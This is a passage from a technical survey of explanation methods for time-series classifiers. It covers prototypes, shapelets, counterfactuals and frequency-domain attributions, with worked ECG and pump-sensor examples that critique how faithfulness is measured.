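TimeX was trained for 5 to 100 epochs, depending on the dataset. Once trained, it needs one forward pass to explain each series. TimeX++ works the same way, and Zheng and colleagues report 3 to 15 minutes of training for each data split. A trained explainer saves computation when there are many series to explain, but Dynamask takes less for a few.

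Dynamask takes about 0.2 seconds per series on PAM, far less than the 49.8 seconds reported in its own paper. Processing many series at once could account for much of the difference. If the comparison also used fewer optimisation steps or fewer mask areas, it understates how well Dynamask can perform.

FIT and WinIT need only the network's outputs. The mask methods learn by gradient descent, and those that pass altered series through the original network must backpropagate through it. TimeX++ is one of these, although Liu and colleagues present it as suitable for black-box classifiers. TimeX needs the network's weights to copy it. The mask methods therefore can't explain a commercial classifier that returns only labels and probabilities.

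Mask scores run from 0 to 1, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. For example, a lowered ST segment might raise the probability of ischaemia to 0.95, and a normal T wave might bring it back down to 0.7. A mask that has to reproduce 0.7 must keep both, and a cardiologist can't tell from the map that they have opposite effects. Learned masks also rank below Integrated Gradients in Jang and colleagues' cumulative removal tests.

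### How a label can leak through the explainer

A trained explainer can also highlight evidence that the original network doesn't use. For example, TimeX's copy of the network that detects the electrical hum in lead V6 could match that network on almost every recording by using the ST segment instead, as the surrogate tree did. The map would then mark the ST segment, and the low training loss would make the map look faithful.

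The shape of the mask can also reveal the label. The mask generator receives the whole recording, so it could learn to keep the first second of ischaemic recordings and the last second of healthy ones. The copy could then predict the label from the position of the gaps, whatever the kept readings contain. Liu and colleagues criticise TimeX for allowing this leakage and argue that it explains why TimeX's results vary more in removal tests. Their constructed example proves that such leakage is possible, but the variation could have other causes, such as unstable training.

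TimeX++ keeps the original network fixed, so the network can't learn a new code. But the conditioner receives the complete input along with the mask, so it can put back evidence that the mask dropped. L_ref is the main safeguard against this. When Zheng and colleagues removed it, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.660 to 0.152 on the heartbeat data and from 0.759 to 0.069 on SeqComb-MV. We would expect this drop if the conditioner had started to preserve the label regardless of what the mask kept.

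The safeguard is weakest for faint signals, because it penalises squared distance. A hum of 0.01 millivolts adds at most 0.0001 to the squared error of each reading, so the conditioner can restore it with almost no penalty. The original network would detect the hum and return "ischaemia", even if the mask had dropped lead V6 entirely. One check is to skip the conditioner, fill the gaps with several kinds of noise or with stretches from other patients' recordings, and see whether the label stays the same. Those fills may be less realistic, but they can't copy the hum from the recording under test.

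## Prototypes, shapelets and counterfactual examples

Attribution maps and masks highlight parts of a single recording. The methods below let the user compare that recording with a typical case, a recurring shape, or a changed version that the model labels differently.

### Prototype networks replace the black box

Most prototype methods train a new network that classifies each series by comparing it with stored examples, instead of explaining an existing classifier. A hospital that already uses a convolutional network for ECGs would have to replace that network to use such a method.

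ProtoTSNet, the design by Małkus and colleagues, works as follows on multivariate series:

1. **Encoding.** The network makes several copies of the series, typically 32. Each copy keeps a random subset of the channels, for example six of the twelve ECG leads, and sets the rest to zero. A separate small encoder turns each copy into one new series, and a further layer mixes the 32 results at each time step.
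2. **Comparison.** A prototype P is a stretch of L steps in this encoded form. The network compares it with every stretch of the encoded input and keeps the best match.
3. **Classification.** Each class score is a weighted sum of the similarities. The weights start at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for the others, and training then adjusts them.
4. **Projection.** At intervals during training, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the closest encoded stretch from a real training series. The user can then look at the matching part of that recording.

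The similarity between a prototype and an encoded input Z is

sim(P, Z) = max over stretches Z̃ of log[ (‖Z̃ − P‖² + 1) / (‖Z̃ − P‖² + ε) ]

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a squared distance of 9 scores 0.11. Only very close matches therefore contribute much.

Małkus and colleagues compared eight methods on 30 multivariate datasets. ProtoTSNet had an average rank of 3.90, the best of the three designs with built-in explanations. The most accurate method, ROCKET, had an average rank of 2.73 but does not explain its predictions.

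The prototypes can be imprecise. In a synthetic test, only the first 40 of 100 time steps carried information about the class, and the rest were random. One prototype still included a large part of the random steps, because matching part of the informative stretch was enough. Each prototype also spans all channels, and the method's channel scores describe the whole model, not a single prototype. For an ECG, the method could show the matching heartbeat in twelve leads but not which lead produced the match.

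The prototype that best matches a test series can also come from the wrong class. On Libras, a dataset of 15 hand movements from sign language, Małkus and colleagues measured how often the best match belonged to the series' true class. The median over the classes was 90%, but the rate was only 8% for one class and 40% for another. The network can still correctly label a series whose best match is from the wrong class, because it adds up all the similarities, but that prototype would then be a poor explanation.

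Built-in prototypes can also be edited. In *Prototype Learning for Medical Time Series Classification via Human–Machine Collaboration* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024), clinicians edit the prototypes of an ECG network, which reached 84.1% accuracy on three types of heart rhythm. However, the encoder that produces the similarities is still a deep network. *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* (2026) describes another multivariate design and acknowledges that its feature extraction "remains implicit".

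### Examples for a network that already exists

The simplest post-hoc alternative is to search the training data. Let h(x) be the network's activations just before its last layer for an input series x. The method computes h(x_i) for every training series x_i and returns the series with the smallest distances ‖h(x) − h(x_i)‖. This requires access to the activations but no retraining.

Małkus and colleagues describe ProtoFac, a post-hoc method that breaks a trained network's activations into a set of prototypes and weights, then replaces some of the network's layers with them. The prototypes must correspond to realistic segments. Because the modified network only approximates the original, users need to check that the two still give the same labels.

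The landmarks in TimeX, the method that learns masks with a retrained copy of the network, summarise explanations rather than whole recordings. Each landmark is a point in the copy's embedding space for masked series, and training moves it towards a group of similar explanations. Users can look at the explanations closest to each landmark. For ischaemia, one landmark might represent maps that mark the ST segment in leads V1 to V3, and another might represent maps that mark it in V5 and V6. If the copy uses different evidence from the original network, the landmarks will summarise the copy's evidence.

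### Why latent similarity can mislead

Two series can be close in a network's activations for a reason that a person wouldn't guess by looking at them. For example, the earlier network that detects a faint electrical hum in lead V6 could have two final activations: 100 times the height of the hum and 5 times the depth of the lowered ST segment, both measured in millivolts.

| Recording | Hum (mV) | ST lowering (mV) | Activations | Distance from patient |
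|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.02 | 0.2 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| A | 0.02 | 0 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | (0, 1) | 2 |

A cardiologist would pick B as the better match because its ST segment is identical to the patient's, but the network's nearest example is A. In practice the error would be harder to notice. Most training recordings with the hum come from ischaemic patients, so the nearest examples would usually show a lowered ST segment too, and the cardiologist would reasonably but wrongly assume that this was what made them similar.

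The evidence that this happens in trained networks comes mainly from images. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that specially crafted noise and JPEG compression artefacts can mislead the comparisons made by ProtoPNet, the image network that ProtoTSNet adapts. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, adds that a similarity score doesn't show whether a match is due to colour, shape or both. It suggests changing one property at a time and checking whether the prototype still matches. For the ECG, that would mean filtering out the hum and searching for the nearest examples again.

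*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a set of latent features counts as an explanation only if every input that meets the same conditions on those features gets the same class. This rules out lists of prototypes that look convincing but don't determine the class. It doesn't tell the user what the features mean, though. For example, a cardiologist could have a correct guarantee about the first activation in the table without knowing that it measures hum.

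### ShapeX: scoring learned shapes

*ShapeX* explains an existing classifier in three stages, using shapelets instead of whole examples. It handles only single-channel series, so it would need an extension to cover the twelve-lead ECG.

First, it learns N shapelets of equal length from the training data. At each time step t, it computes how well each shapelet fits and converts these similarities I_{t,n} into activations:

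A_{t,n} = exp(I_{t,n}) / Σ_m exp(I_{t,m})

Training combines three losses. The first rewards activations that predict the class, the second pulls each shapelet towards its best-matching stretch of the series, and the third penalises shapelets that resemble each other.

Second, it divides a new series into segments. The segment for shapelet n consists of the steps where A_{t,n} exceeds a threshold. The activations at each step add to 1, so they measure only how well each shapelet fits relative to the others. With two shapelets, similarities of 6 and 2.9 give the first an activation of 0.96, and so do similarities of 0.1 and −3. A segment can therefore exist where no shapelet fits well.

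Third, it computes a Shapley value for each segment from the classifier's outputs. It removes a segment by replacing it with a straight line between the values at its two ends, which avoids sudden jumps. To run faster, it tests only combinations of segments that are connected in time. It then divides each score by the segment's length and takes the absolute value, so the map doesn't show whether a segment supports or opposes the class.

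The straight line is a poor replacement for some of the evidence in an ECG. A lowered ST segment, for example, can be nearly flat. If the learned segment starts and ends inside it, the line runs along the same low level and changes almost nothing, so the learned segment would score close to zero even if the network relied on it.

### What the ShapeX results measure

The main tests used a transformer and four synthetic datasets with planted patterns, called motifs. In the two MCC datasets, the class depends on how many motifs a series contains, and in the two MTC datasets it depends on their type. E marks datasets whose motifs are as tall as the background, and H marks those whose motifs are taller. The tests also used a real ECG dataset, with the QRS complex as the correct answer.

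The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve. The third column comes from an experiment that used the shapelet activations as the map, without scoring segments.

| Dataset | Best other method | Shapelet activations alone | Full ShapeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC-E | 0.476 | 0.610 | 0.641 |
| MCC-H | 0.639 | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| MTC-E | 0.248 | 0.579 | 0.610 |
| ECG | 0.660 | 0.698 | 0.723 |

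ShapeX is clearly better at finding these patterns, especially when they are no taller than their surroundings. But the maps in the third column use shapelets that come from the dataset's labels, not from the classifier's outputs, so they contain no information about the classifier. They still beat every other method in the table. A high score on this test therefore mostly reflects finding patterns that separate the classes in the data, rather than finding what the network used.

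A comparison of classifiers suggests the same thing. On the ECG dataset, ShapeX scored 0.723 for the transformer, 0.720 for a convolutional network and 0.721 for an LSTM, while Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.418 to 0.504. *ShapeX* interprets this stability as robustness and attributes it to the method's ability to preserve causal relationships. That could be right if all three networks rely on the QRS complex, but the scores would also be this similar if the explanation barely depended on the network.

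The argument that ShapeX reveals causes relies on a proof that each segment's Shapley value equals the average effect of keeping the segment instead of masking it. This equality is true, but it follows from the definition of a Shapley value and would hold for segments of any shape, so it doesn't show that shapelets are the right segments.

Better evidence of faithfulness comes from a test on 112 real datasets, in which the experimenters altered the steps each method ranked lowest. The classifier's performance stayed highest on average with ShapeX's rankings. Replacing the learned segments with equal-length ones also worsened performance on two datasets. By contrast, Papadeas and colleagues found that equal segments usually do as well as any others, although they didn't test segments learned from class labels.

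### Are classes decided by shapelets?

ShapeX assumes that a few short patterns determine the class. Its synthetic datasets can't test this assumption, because their classes are defined by planted motifs. The assumption is reasonable for a disorder that distorts the QRS complex, but less so in three other cases:

- **Intervals.** In atrioventricular block, the P wave and the QRS complex may both look normal, with too long a gap between them. Shapelets that cover only one wave each would match healthy and diseased heartbeats equally well. A single shapelet would have to span both waves and the gap.
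- **Counts.** All places where a shapelet fits belong to the same segment. If three abnormal beats lead to one label and two to another, the map can mark the beats but can't show that their number mattered.
- **Slow trends.** A pump that warms by two degrees over a month may contain no distinctive short pattern.

Schlegel and Seidl (2026) point out in *What-If Explanations Over Time* that counterfactual methods which change only short segments may find no valid change if a subtle global trend determines the label.

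The scoring stage provides some protection against shapelets that the classifier ignores, because removing a matching segment should have little effect and the segment's score should be low. But this stage can only reject candidates. If the classifier relies on something that no shapelet describes, such as a hum throughout the recording, ShapeX has no segment that represents it.

### What makes a good counterfactual

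For an ECG labelled "ischaemia", a counterfactual x′ might be the same recording with a higher ST segment and the label "healthy". Researchers judge counterfactuals by four main criteria:

- **Validity:** the model assigns x′ to the intended class, c′.
- **Closeness:** the total change is small, usually measured by the sum of absolute differences (L1) or the square root of the summed squares (L2).
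- **Sparsity:** few of the T × D values change. For time series, researchers also prefer changes that form a few continuous stretches.
- **Realism:** x′ could plausibly have occurred. Refoyo and Luengo (2025), in *Multi-SpaCE*, estimate this with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild real series. If it rebuilds x′ much less accurately than x, then x′ is probably unusual.

These criteria conflict. Raising 100 readings of the example ECG by 0.1 millivolts gives an L2 distance of 1. This changes 0.17% of the values and could be a visible correction to a few ST segments. Changing all 60,000 readings by 0.004 millivolts gives almost the same distance, but the change would be invisible on a printed trace.

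### Borrowing from real recordings

Native Guide, a method for single-channel series, starts with x's nearest unlike neighbour, which is the closest training series from another class. It uses an attribution method, such as a class activation map, to find an influential region of the neighbour, and copies the values there into the same region of x. It then lengthens the copied stretch until the predicted label changes.

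Refoyo and Luengo list Native Guide among the few methods that guarantee validity, but Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*, say that methods of this kind can fail to change the label. The guarantee holds if the copied stretch may grow to cover the whole series and the model gives the neighbour the intended label, because x′ can then become the neighbour itself. Even then, a change that replaces most of the recording explains little.

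Copying real values doesn't guarantee a realistic result either. If the neighbour's heartbeats are not aligned in time with the patient's, the copied segment might add a second QRS complex or remove one. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in methods that blend a series with its nearest unlike neighbour.

CoMTE extends the idea to multivariate series by swapping whole channels. It takes a real series from the intended class, called the donor, and searches for a small set of channels that changes the label when replaced with the donor's. This suits machine sensors, where each channel has a physical meaning, but it can't show when in the recording the evidence occurred. *TriShGAN* (2025) criticises it for changing more than necessary, since it replaces the whole channel even if only one second of it matters.

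Whole-channel swaps can also break the relations between channels. In a correctly recorded ECG, lead III equals lead II minus lead I. Suppose leads I, II and III are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 millivolts at some moment. If a swap replaces lead II with a donor's value of 1.2 millivolts, lead III should become 0.8 but stays at 0.5, so the real channels form a combination that no correctly recorded ECG could contain.

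### Searching for a change

Optimisation-based methods create new values instead of borrowing them. The basic version minimises

loss(F(x′), c′) + λ · distance(x, x′)

The first term pushes the model's prediction towards the intended class, and λ sets how strongly the second keeps x′ close to x. Such methods usually follow gradients, which some estimate from the model's outputs. They tend to change almost every value by a tiny amount.

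Zheng and colleagues argue that these changes act like adversarial attacks and are not meaningful explanations, so they allow changes only inside a learned mask. They are right that such a counterfactual is hard to interpret, but it may still be faithful. For the network that detects the hum, the correct counterfactual is a faint change along all of lead V6. Restricting the search to a mask around the ST segments would exclude it.

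Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidate changes, combine and alter them, and select the best over many rounds. In Refoyo and Luengo's Multi-SpaCE, each candidate is a mask of zeros and ones that shows which values to take from the nearest unlike neighbour. The search first uses one mask for all channels, which needs 5,000 entries for the example ECG, and then refines a separate mask for each channel, with 60,000 entries in total. Mutations lengthen, shorten or remove existing stretches of replaced values, so the changes stay in continuous pieces.

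Multi-SpaCE returns a range of counterfactuals, all of them valid, and none can improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. A user can choose between, say, a short change that looks slightly unusual and a longer one that looks natural.

Other methods change a compressed version of the series and use an autoencoder to turn it back into a full series. Li and colleagues train a network to propose such changes. During training, the network receives a reward of 1 if the classifier assigns the rebuilt series to the intended class and 0 otherwise, so training needs only the classifier's predictions. Once trained, the network generates each counterfactual in one pass. On 13 single-channel datasets, its changes were larger in total than those of methods that edit short stretches of the series.

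Rebuilding a recording with an autoencoder can itself change the label. The autoencoder may smooth away a faint hum, and the network would then classify the recording as healthy even if nothing else had changed. In that case, the visible change to the ST segment would be irrelevant. Users can check for this by passing the unedited original through the autoencoder and classifying the output.

### How the families compare

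In their survey, Schlegel and Seidl rate the main families from published results and their own judgement, not from a single controlled experiment.

| Family | Source of the changes | Sparsity | Realism | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation-based | New values found by minimising a loss | Low | Low to medium | Low |
| Evolutionary | Many candidates improved over rounds | High | Medium to high | High |
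| Instance-based, such as Native Guide | Parts of real series | Medium to high | High | Medium |
| Latent-space | Changes to a compressed series | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Segment-based | Replaced shapelets or other short patterns | High | High | Medium |

In Schlegel and Seidl's experiments, evolutionary methods changed as little as 10% of a series, while unconstrained optimisation could change over 70% of the time points by very small amounts. Evolutionary searches can take minutes to hours for a single series.

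According to the survey, many methods have reported validity near 100%, but Refoyo and Luengo say that most methods can't guarantee validity and that several have low success rates. The survey's statement applies to cases where "a counterfactual can be found", which may explain the difference. A method that finds no counterfactual for half of the inputs could still have 100% validity on the rest.

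### Two swaps that both change the label

Suppose a network monitors a pump through its temperature, vibration and pressure. Let a be 1 if the temperature is high and 0 if it is normal, and let b be the same for vibration. The network ignores pressure and computes

P(failing) = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 4a − 2b))

The pump has high temperature and strong vibration, so the probability of failure is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73 and the label is "failing". A donor recording from a healthy pump has normal values in all three channels.

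| Channels taken from the donor | P(failing) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | Failing |
| Pressure | 0.73 | Failing |
| Vibration | 0.27 | Healthy |
| Temperature | 0.05 | Healthy |
| Temperature and vibration | 0.01 | Healthy |

Swapping in either the donor's vibration or its temperature alone changes the label, so both swaps are valid counterfactuals that change one channel. If the donor's vibration differs less from the original than its temperature does, a method that prefers small changes will return the vibration swap.

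The label "failing" required both strong vibration and an abnormal temperature, and temperature has twice the weight of vibration. Strong vibration with a normal temperature gives a failure probability of only 0.05. The counterfactual correctly identifies one change that is sufficient to get the label "healthy", but not what was sufficient for "failing" or which channel counted more. An engineer might therefore wrongly conclude that the pump was labelled "failing" because of its vibration alone.

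Showing both swaps would make it clear that the label depended on each channel. With twelve ECG leads there are only 4,095 possible swaps from one donor, so a program could test them all and list all the smallest sets that change the label. The list would still depend on the donor, since channels from a pump with slightly weaker vibration might not change the label at all.

Schlegel and Seidl describe a similar choice for an engine recording from the FordA dataset, where three different changes could produce the same new label. One method might shift the whole series down, another might replace an oscillation near step 100, and a third might change a dip near step 250.

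A swap can also change more than the user notices. Suppose CoMTE replaces lead V6 of an ischaemic patient's ECG with a healthy donor's, and the network that detects the hum now returns "healthy". The cardiologist sees a normal ST segment in place of a lowered one and takes it to be the reason for the new output. But the donor's lead also lacks the hum. Testing the patient's own V6 with the hum filtered out, and the donor's V6 with the hum added, would separate the two explanations. This network would classify the first as healthy and the second as ischaemic, regardless of the ST segment.

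## Explanations in terms of frequency, trend and source

The electrical hum in lead V6 runs through the whole recording, so a map over time points can't tie it to any particular moment. If the hum adds 0.5 to the model's predicted probability of ischaemia, the lead's 5,000 readings get an average score of 0.0001 each. Those scores may be correct, but a cardiologist would see only a faint tint along the trace. A map over frequencies could put nearly all of the 0.5 on one entry at 50 or 60 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), which an engineer would recognise as mains electricity.

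Such maps usually rely on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, an amplitude (its height) and a phase (the point in its cycle where it starts). The transform is reversible, so the waves contain the same information as the readings.

### A classifier made of two filters

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, build a small classifier by hand so that they know exactly how it works. Each input is a single wave, with a frequency near 1 Hz for class 1 and near 4 Hz for class 2. The network has one convolutional layer with two filters, a low-pass filter for frequencies below 2.5 Hz and a high-pass filter for those above. It then sets negative values to zero and averages each filter's output over all positions, including the zeros. If the wave has amplitude a and a filter multiplies it by b, the average is a·b/π. The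 filter that blocks the wave outputs almost nothing, so the larger output gives the class.

Integrated Gradients over time points produces a map with high scores at regular intervals. We can calculate these scores if the filters are ideal and the baseline is zero. Doubling the input doubles the output, so the gradient is constant along the path from the baseline to the input, and each reading's score is its value times its gradient. The table gives these scores, multiplied by the number of readings, for a wave of amplitude 1.

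| Position in the wave | 1 Hz wave, low-pass output | 4 Hz wave, high-pass output |
|---|---|---|
| Crest | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| Zero crossing | 0 | 0 |
| Trough | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Both columns average 1/π, or 0.32, over a full cycle, which is the network's output. The map is therefore accurate, but it suggests that the network detects crests, or crests and troughs. If the recording of the 1 Hz wave started a quarter of a second later, all the bright bands would move but the output would stay the same.

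The frequency map assigns the whole 0.32 to 1 Hz for the first wave and to 4 Hz for the second. This is much easier to read and matches how the filters work. But the test is too easy to show that the map reflects the filters. Each input contains only one frequency, and with a zero baseline every absent frequency scores zero. Any network that responds differently to the wave and to silence would therefore get a map with the same single bar.

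An input that contains both waves is a better test. The low-pass filter blocks the 4 Hz wave, so the frequency map gives that wave zero and still gives 0.32 to the 1 Hz wave. Adding the 4 Hz wave changes the time map even though the output stays the same, because the time map multiplies the same gradients by different readings. An eighth of a second after a crest that both waves share, the time map's score goes from 0.67 to −0.28.

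### Labels that depend on frequency, phase or amplitude

Earlier experiments found the same problem in trained networks. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, studied labels that depend on latent properties, which belong to the whole series and not to any one stretch of it. They ran ten synthetic experiments. In four, the label depended on whether the series contained a shapelet a fifth of its length. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the strongest wave. They tested each of these three properties once with a single wave and once with ten.

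Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP, applied to several networks, produced maps that were not interpretable when the label depended on a latent property. The networks had mostly learned these tasks. A plain convolutional network reached 96.1% accuracy for frequency, 96.3% for phase and 99.8% for amplitude, but only 62.2% for shapelets. An LSTM reached only 51.6% for phase, which is close to guessing, so a poor map there is weak evidence against the explanation method.

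When several maps make no sense, Schröder and colleagues recommend counterfactuals. In their examples, the reader could see differences in amplitude and phase by directly comparing the original wave with the one Native Guide had altered. An earlier workshop paper, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, stated that no existing post-hoc method could highlight latent information. It named Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT as candidates for redesign.

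### Integrated Gradients in other coordinates

Kechris and colleagues propose Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, which adapts Integrated Gradients to explain a prediction in terms of components such as waves instead of individual readings. Let Φ be an invertible transform, and let z = Φ(x) be the transformed series, such as a list of waves. Placing the inverse in front of the network gives a new function, G(z) = F_c(Φ⁻¹(z)), where F_c is the network's probability for class c. G returns the same probability as the original network but takes waves as input. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) uses the same construction to run nine existing attribution methods in other domains without retraining the network.

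If the new coordinates are real numbers, the score of coordinate i is

IG_i(z) = (z_i − z′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂G(z′ + α(z − z′)) / ∂z_i dα

where z′ = Φ(x′) is the transformed baseline. This is ordinary Integrated Gradients applied to G.

Suppose a series has two readings, 5 and 3, the model's output is their squared difference, (5 − 3)² = 4, and the baseline is zero. The same series can be written as a mean of 4 and a half-difference of 1.

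| Coordinates | First score | Second score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading, second reading | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Mean, half-difference | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both rows are correct. Only the second makes it obvious that the output ignores the overall level.

The sums agree because completeness doesn't depend on what the coordinates represent. As α goes from 0 to 1, G changes at a rate equal to the sum over i of (z_i − z′_i) · ∂G/∂z_i. Integrating this rate gives the total change, G(z) − G(z′), which equals F_c(x) − F_c(x′) because the inverse transform recovers the original series.

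Fourier coefficients are complex numbers, z = p + iq, so the formula needs one more step. Kechris and colleagues treat p and q as two ordinary inputs and add their scores, which preserves completeness. In compact form, the score is

IG_k(z) = 2 ∫₀¹ Re[ (∂G/∂z_k) · (z_k − z′_k) ] dα

where Re takes the real part. The factor of 2 is there because the complex derivative is defined as ½(∂G/∂p − i·∂G/∂q).

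The Fourier transform is linear, so a straight path between two sets of Fourier coefficients is also a straight path between the two series. The network receives exactly the same inputs as in ordinary Integrated Gradients, and only how the score is divided changes. With a nonlinear transform, such as the cepstrum, the path goes through different series. The cepstrum involves the logarithm of the Fourier coefficients, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so a silent signal has no cepstrum and the usual zero baseline needs special treatment.

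Changing coordinates can also change what zero means. Rezaei and Liu describe a "difference space", in which each entry is the change since the previous reading, so zero means no change. On one ECG, this concentrated the map on the heartbeat. It would be less suitable for ischaemia, since a flat, lowered ST segment has differences near zero and the map would highlight the segment's edges instead.

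### Other ways to score frequencies

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, also place an inverse transform in front of the network. Their main version uses layer-wise relevance propagation and starts from a finished time map with a score R_n for each of N readings. It divides each reading's score among the waves in proportion to how much they contribute to that reading:

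R_k = (r_k / √N) · Σ_n cos(2πkn/N + θ_k) · R_n / x_n

Here r_k and θ_k are the amplitude and phase of wave k. The total score stays the same. Kechris and colleagues show that this approach is equivalent to theirs for Integrated Gradients and the Fourier transform. This approach adds only one step to an existing map, but the division by x_n needs a correction for readings near zero.

Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to recognise spoken digits after adding noise to every recording of "zero". The network then labelled 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the digit. In the time map, the only visible sign of this was that the silent parts before and after the word had become relevant. The frequency map showed relevance concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

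Vielhaben and colleagues also examined a network that classifies single heartbeats. The time map highlighted the QRS complex, but in 44.3% of the test samples the highest-scoring frequency was zero, which represents the mean of the signal. They conclude that the network relies on a spurious shortcut. The frequency scores are evidence that the network relies on the mean, but the mean may not be spurious. They padded each beat to a fixed length, and if they padded with zeros, the mean depends partly on how long the beat lasts, which a cardiologist would also use.

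FreqRISE works like TimeREISE, but its random masks remove frequencies instead of stretches of time. It converts the remaining frequencies back into a series before running the network, and it needs only the network's outputs. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on a task with 16 classes, defined by which of four frequencies were present. For a network trained on very noisy data, all of FreqRISE's top-ranked frequencies were correct, compared with 52.4% for Integrated Gradients and 63.8% for layer-wise relevance propagation. Each explanation took 3,000 network runs in that test and 10,000 for speech. The method also gives irrelevant frequencies small non-zero scores, which users have to remove with a threshold.

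FLEXtime learns a mask, as Dynamask does, but over frequency bands. Natural signals rarely concentrate on one exact frequency, and deleting single frequencies can leave artefacts. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, therefore split the series with L band-pass filters h_l and learn how much of each band to keep:

x̃ = Σ_l m_l · (h_l ∗ x)

The ∗ stands for the sliding multiplication that a convolutional layer performs. Training rewards the mask for preserving the original prediction and penalises it if its average exceeds a chosen limit.

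One test on six tasks kept only the 10% of frequencies that each method ranked highest and measured the network's probability for the true class. FLEXtime had the best average rank, 1.8, and FreqRISE came second with 2.3. FLEXtime's settings were chosen by the same measure on validation data, which may have helped it. The measure also left little room to separate methods on the ECG task, where random frequencies scored 0.811 and FLEXtime 0.868. A check on a recording of the word "six" is more convincing. FLEXtime marked high frequencies that the other methods had missed, and the network still recognised the digit from those alone.

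### When a frequency occurs

A Fourier map shows which frequencies matter but not when they occur. This would be a problem for atrioventricular block, where the evidence is the time between the P wave and the QRS complex. The short-time Fourier transform divides the series into windows and analyses each one separately, but short windows blur the frequencies. A window of 0.2 seconds can only separate frequencies that are at least about 5 Hz apart. In Vielhaben and colleagues' low-noise synthetic test, the share of positive relevance on the correct frequencies fell from 0.94 for the whole series to 0.36 for windows a tenth as long.

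Wavelets reduce this problem by using short pulses for high frequencies and longer ones for low frequencies. The simplest, the Haar wavelet, repeatedly replaces neighbouring values with their average and their difference, much like the two-reading example. *MIX* (Tran, Doan and colleagues, 2025) uses the Haar wavelet to build several views of a series at different levels of detail. It uses the explanation from the best view to refine the others, then selects the most informative features across all views and marks them on the original series.

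Tran and colleagues report that MIX was the most faithful method in 24 of 33 combinations of data and network, and the most robust in 27. One of its competitors was SpectralX, a framework that runs existing perturbation methods on time-frequency data, introduced in *Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024). Tran and colleagues leave multivariate series to future work.

A newer method, XACT, learns masks over short-time Fourier or wavelet coefficients. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) tests it on telephone key tones, where each class is a pair of frequencies that sound briefly among distracting tones. On average, 97.0% of XACT's two highest-scoring entries were correct, compared with 93.3% for FreqRISE and 83.6% for layer-wise relevance propagation. On real sleep and speech recordings, no method was best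 on every measure.

| Method | What it scores | How it finds the scores | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual inspection layers | Frequencies, with or without time | Extends an attribution method through an inverse transform | Depends on the attribution method |
| Cross-domain Integrated Gradients | Coordinates of any differentiable, invertible transform | Averages gradients along a path | Gradients |
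| FreqRISE | Frequencies, with or without time | Averages outputs over random masks | Outputs |
| FLEXtime | Frequency bands | Learns a mask | Gradients |
| XACT | Short-time Fourier or wavelet coefficients | Learns a mask | Gradients |
| MIX | Segments in several wavelet views | Refines and combines gradient-based scores | Gradients |

### Deleting 3% of a pulse signal

Kechris and colleagues tested their method on a regression network that estimates heart rate, in beats per minute, from an optical sensor on the wrist. A clean signal consists mainly of one wave at the heart rate and a weaker one at twice that frequency, but arm movements add others. The frequency map marked the two heart waves in an example where the network's estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, but marked frequencies unrelated to the heart in another where it was off by 26.78.

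In a test on 15 people, they deleted the highest-scoring features and measured how much the estimate changed. The table gives the average change in beats per minute.

| Features deleted | Top frequencies | Top time points | Random frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.125% | 66.39 | 10.13 | 8.53 |
| 25% | 133.56 | 50.86 | 37.03 |
| 50% | 127.13 | 104.84 | 68.34 |

The difference between 66.39 and 10.13 is weaker evidence for the frequency map than it looks, because the two deletions remove very different amounts of signal. For a pure wave with 256 readings and a whole number of cycles, deleting 3.125% means deleting eight entries. The wave occupies only two mirrored entries in the Fourier transform, so deleting eight is more than enough to remove it completely. The eight largest readings contain at most 6.25% of the wave's energy (the sum of its squared values), so deleting them leaves most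 of the wave, and the network can still detect its frequency.

Setting a few readings to zero also creates sudden gaps, while removing a frequency leaves a smooth series. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that deletion tests can't accurately compare domains for this reason. Some of the altered pulse signals were probably far from the training data, because an average change of 133 beats per minute is larger than most people's resting heart rate.

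The comparison within the frequency domain is fairer. Deleting the top 3.125% of frequencies moved the estimate by 66.39 beats per minute, while deleting the same number of random frequencies moved it by 8.53. The frequency scores therefore identify frequencies that strongly affect the output. The test doesn't include deleting random time points, so we can't judge the time map in the same way.

### Sources and trends

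A model's output can also be explained in terms of the sources mixed together in its input, rather than frequencies. Each electrode in a brain recording picks up a mixture of signals, including brain activity, muscle movements and electrical noise. Independent component analysis (ICA) estimates how the signals were mixed and separates them into components that are as statistically independent as possible. Kechris and colleagues used ICA to explain a transformer that detects epileptic seizures. In one recording with 19 channels, a component containing most of the seizure activity scored highest, and the components with muscle activity scored close to zero.

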